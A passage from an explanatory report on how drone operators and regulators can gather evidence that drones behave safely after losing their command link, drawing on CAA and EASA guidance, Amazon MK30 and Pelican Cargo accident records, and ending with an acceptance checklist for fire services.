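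Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The disagreement affects which conditions Amazon needed to retest. Both accounts blame the update, though, and flights with the old software could not have revealed a fault that the new software introduced.

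The second crash also shows why aircraft with the same software don't fail independently. They all share any fault in that software, so an operator should test an update on one drone before installing it on the rest.

EASA tells manufacturers to freeze the design before testing begins. A later change to the aircraft, the control unit or the command link may invalidate earlier flight hours, and in extreme cases the manufacturer has to start again. This check doesn't cover external services, so a mobile operator can change its network without triggering new tests of the drone. Anyone who relies on that network should repeat their own link tests after a major change.

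The CAA warns that flight hours don't allow an accurate analysis of software. Unlike wear in a motor, which builds up gradually, a software fault can stay hidden for thousands of hours until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. The CAA recommends additional methods such as model checking, which works through the possible states of a system mathematically.

After an update that affects navigation, battery estimates or lost-link behaviour, a crew should treat its earlier link-cut tests as evidence about the old version only. Sixty tests of the new version without a failure support a failure rate below 5%. To claim a rate below 1% again, the crew needs another 240 such tests, or evidence from the manufacturer that the update couldn't have affected the earlier results. A fire service should also turn off automatic updates, so that a crew doesn't end up flying an untested version during a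 flood.

Limited operation can begin once the drone has passed its tests. In the CAA's example, an operator starts at level II, flying over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the operator may move to level III and fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, under otherwise identical conditions. The operator must also show that the busier area brings no new hazards, or address them through testing or analysis.

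A fire service that flies 200 hours a year would need 15 years to reach 3,000 hours. The CAA may let operators pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent, so neighbouring services have a good reason to buy the same model. In the EU, manufacturers who want to use flight-hour evidence at level III should ask their competent authority for guidance, according to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS operated in* (2024).

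Even with official approval, the service should add one difficulty at a time, such as darkness, stronger wind or a route behind a hill. It should repeat the link-cut tests at each step. After a failure, it should return to the previous step until it has found the cause and tested the fix.

### What the delivery companies' record shows

Delivery companies fly far more than any test team. Zipline and Wing had together completed more than 2 million deliveries by November 2025, according to FLYING. Amazon says its drones delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and fly nearly 6,000 a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. These company totals don't show how many flights lost their links.

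Accident counts depend on how each organization classifies an event. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then made a safe contingent landing. Amazon reported it and the FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and didn't investigate. Amazon calls this kind of landing "a planned safety feature" on its website, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. That fairly describes the landing, but not the collision that caused it.

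A count of NTSB investigations would therefore leave out the Waco accident. NTSB officials told GAO in October 2024 that the board had investigated 37 domestic drone incidents since 2006. That figure reflects how rarely the board investigates drones, so it can't be used as a crash rate.

The best-documented commercial accident of this period happened in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' record, gives the timeline. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 a.m., found no obstruction, and wasn't due to scan again until about midday. A construction crew put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, in calm, clear weather, an MK30 drone on its planned route hit the crane.

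A second MK30 hit the same crane about nine minutes later, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). A working command link could have saved it only if somebody at Amazon had realised in that time that the first had hit the crane. An operator needs a rule that stops other flights on a route as soon as one drone disappears there.

Amazon said its internal review found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. It added visual inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions, and planned to resume flights two days after the crash, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. More inspections should help on a fixed delivery route, but a drone that depends on them isn't ready for a town where a storm is still bringing down trees and cables.

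On 20 November 2026, a year after the Waco accident, another MK30 hit a cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. Mint reports that it lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that it also hit power lines. The FAA is investigating, and the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate when Mint reported the crash. Operators whose drones climb out of gardens should test them under a hanging cable.

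In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon was still looking for the cause when Ryan reported the crash in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. In March, another company's drone, a Pelican Cargo, hit a tree while descending. NTSB Reports (2026) gives the probable cause as an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan. The operator had also overlooked a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor to detect it.

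| Accident | Sensing or planning | Software | Command link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | Wrong height reading | Recent update | Not blamed |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Failed to keep clear of a cart | No fault identified | Not blamed |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | New crane not detected | Amazon found no fault | Not blamed |
| Waco, November 2025 | Cable not avoided | Not reported | Not blamed |
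| Richardson, February 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Pelican Cargo, March 2026 | Wrong tree height in the plan | Not blamed | Not blamed |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Cable not avoided | Under investigation | Not blamed so far |

In most of these accounts, the drone appears to have failed to detect something or had bad information about it. A better radio would probably not have prevented those collisions. Like the Hurricane Ian losses, these accidents don't show how often links dropped.

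The companies may already hold much better evidence. If one flight in 100 lost its link, 2 million deliveries would include 20,000 lost links. If every one of those drones followed its plan, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 6,700 lost links, far lower than a fire service could establish through its own tests. Regulators should ask the companies how many links were lost and what each drone did next.

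Even those figures would come from delivery flights. An MK30 works within about 7.5 miles of a fixed base, on routes that staff can inspect, and a recovery team can collect it if it lands early. After a hurricane, a crew may have to choose a home point in a car park it has never seen, with the cell network down and cables hanging across the road. Two million safe deliveries on familiar routes would be weak evidence that the crew's first flight there would be safe.

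### An acceptance checklist

A fire service or regulator can use this list before allowing flights on which the drone may lose its link. If some evidence is missing, it can restrict the flights instead of refusing them. For example, it can still allow a drone that hasn't passed its wire tests to fly over open water.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The aircraft holds the right plan | A copy read back from the aircraft, with the home point, distance home and return height checked by a second person |
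| It recognises a lost link | Bench records for a lost uplink, a lost downlink and a frozen control station |
| It follows the plan alone | 300 clean link cuts in representative conditions, with no help from the pilot, for a failure rate below about 1% |
| It can get home | Landings with the planned battery margin after link cuts near the point of no return, in the strongest permitted headwind |
| It copes with a second fault | Test records for bad satellite navigation, a low battery and a blocked landing site |
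| It avoids unmapped obstacles | Tests with wires, trees and a crane missing from its map, or a written limit to inspected routes |
| It stays inside its area | Flight tracks, and a test of the termination system over its separate radio |
| It reconnects safely | Tests in which the drone keeps to its plan until an identified pilot deliberately takes over |
| The evidence is current | The software version on every test record, and repeat tests after relevant updates |
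| One failure stops the others | A written rule and a timed drill for stopping every drone on the same route or software version |
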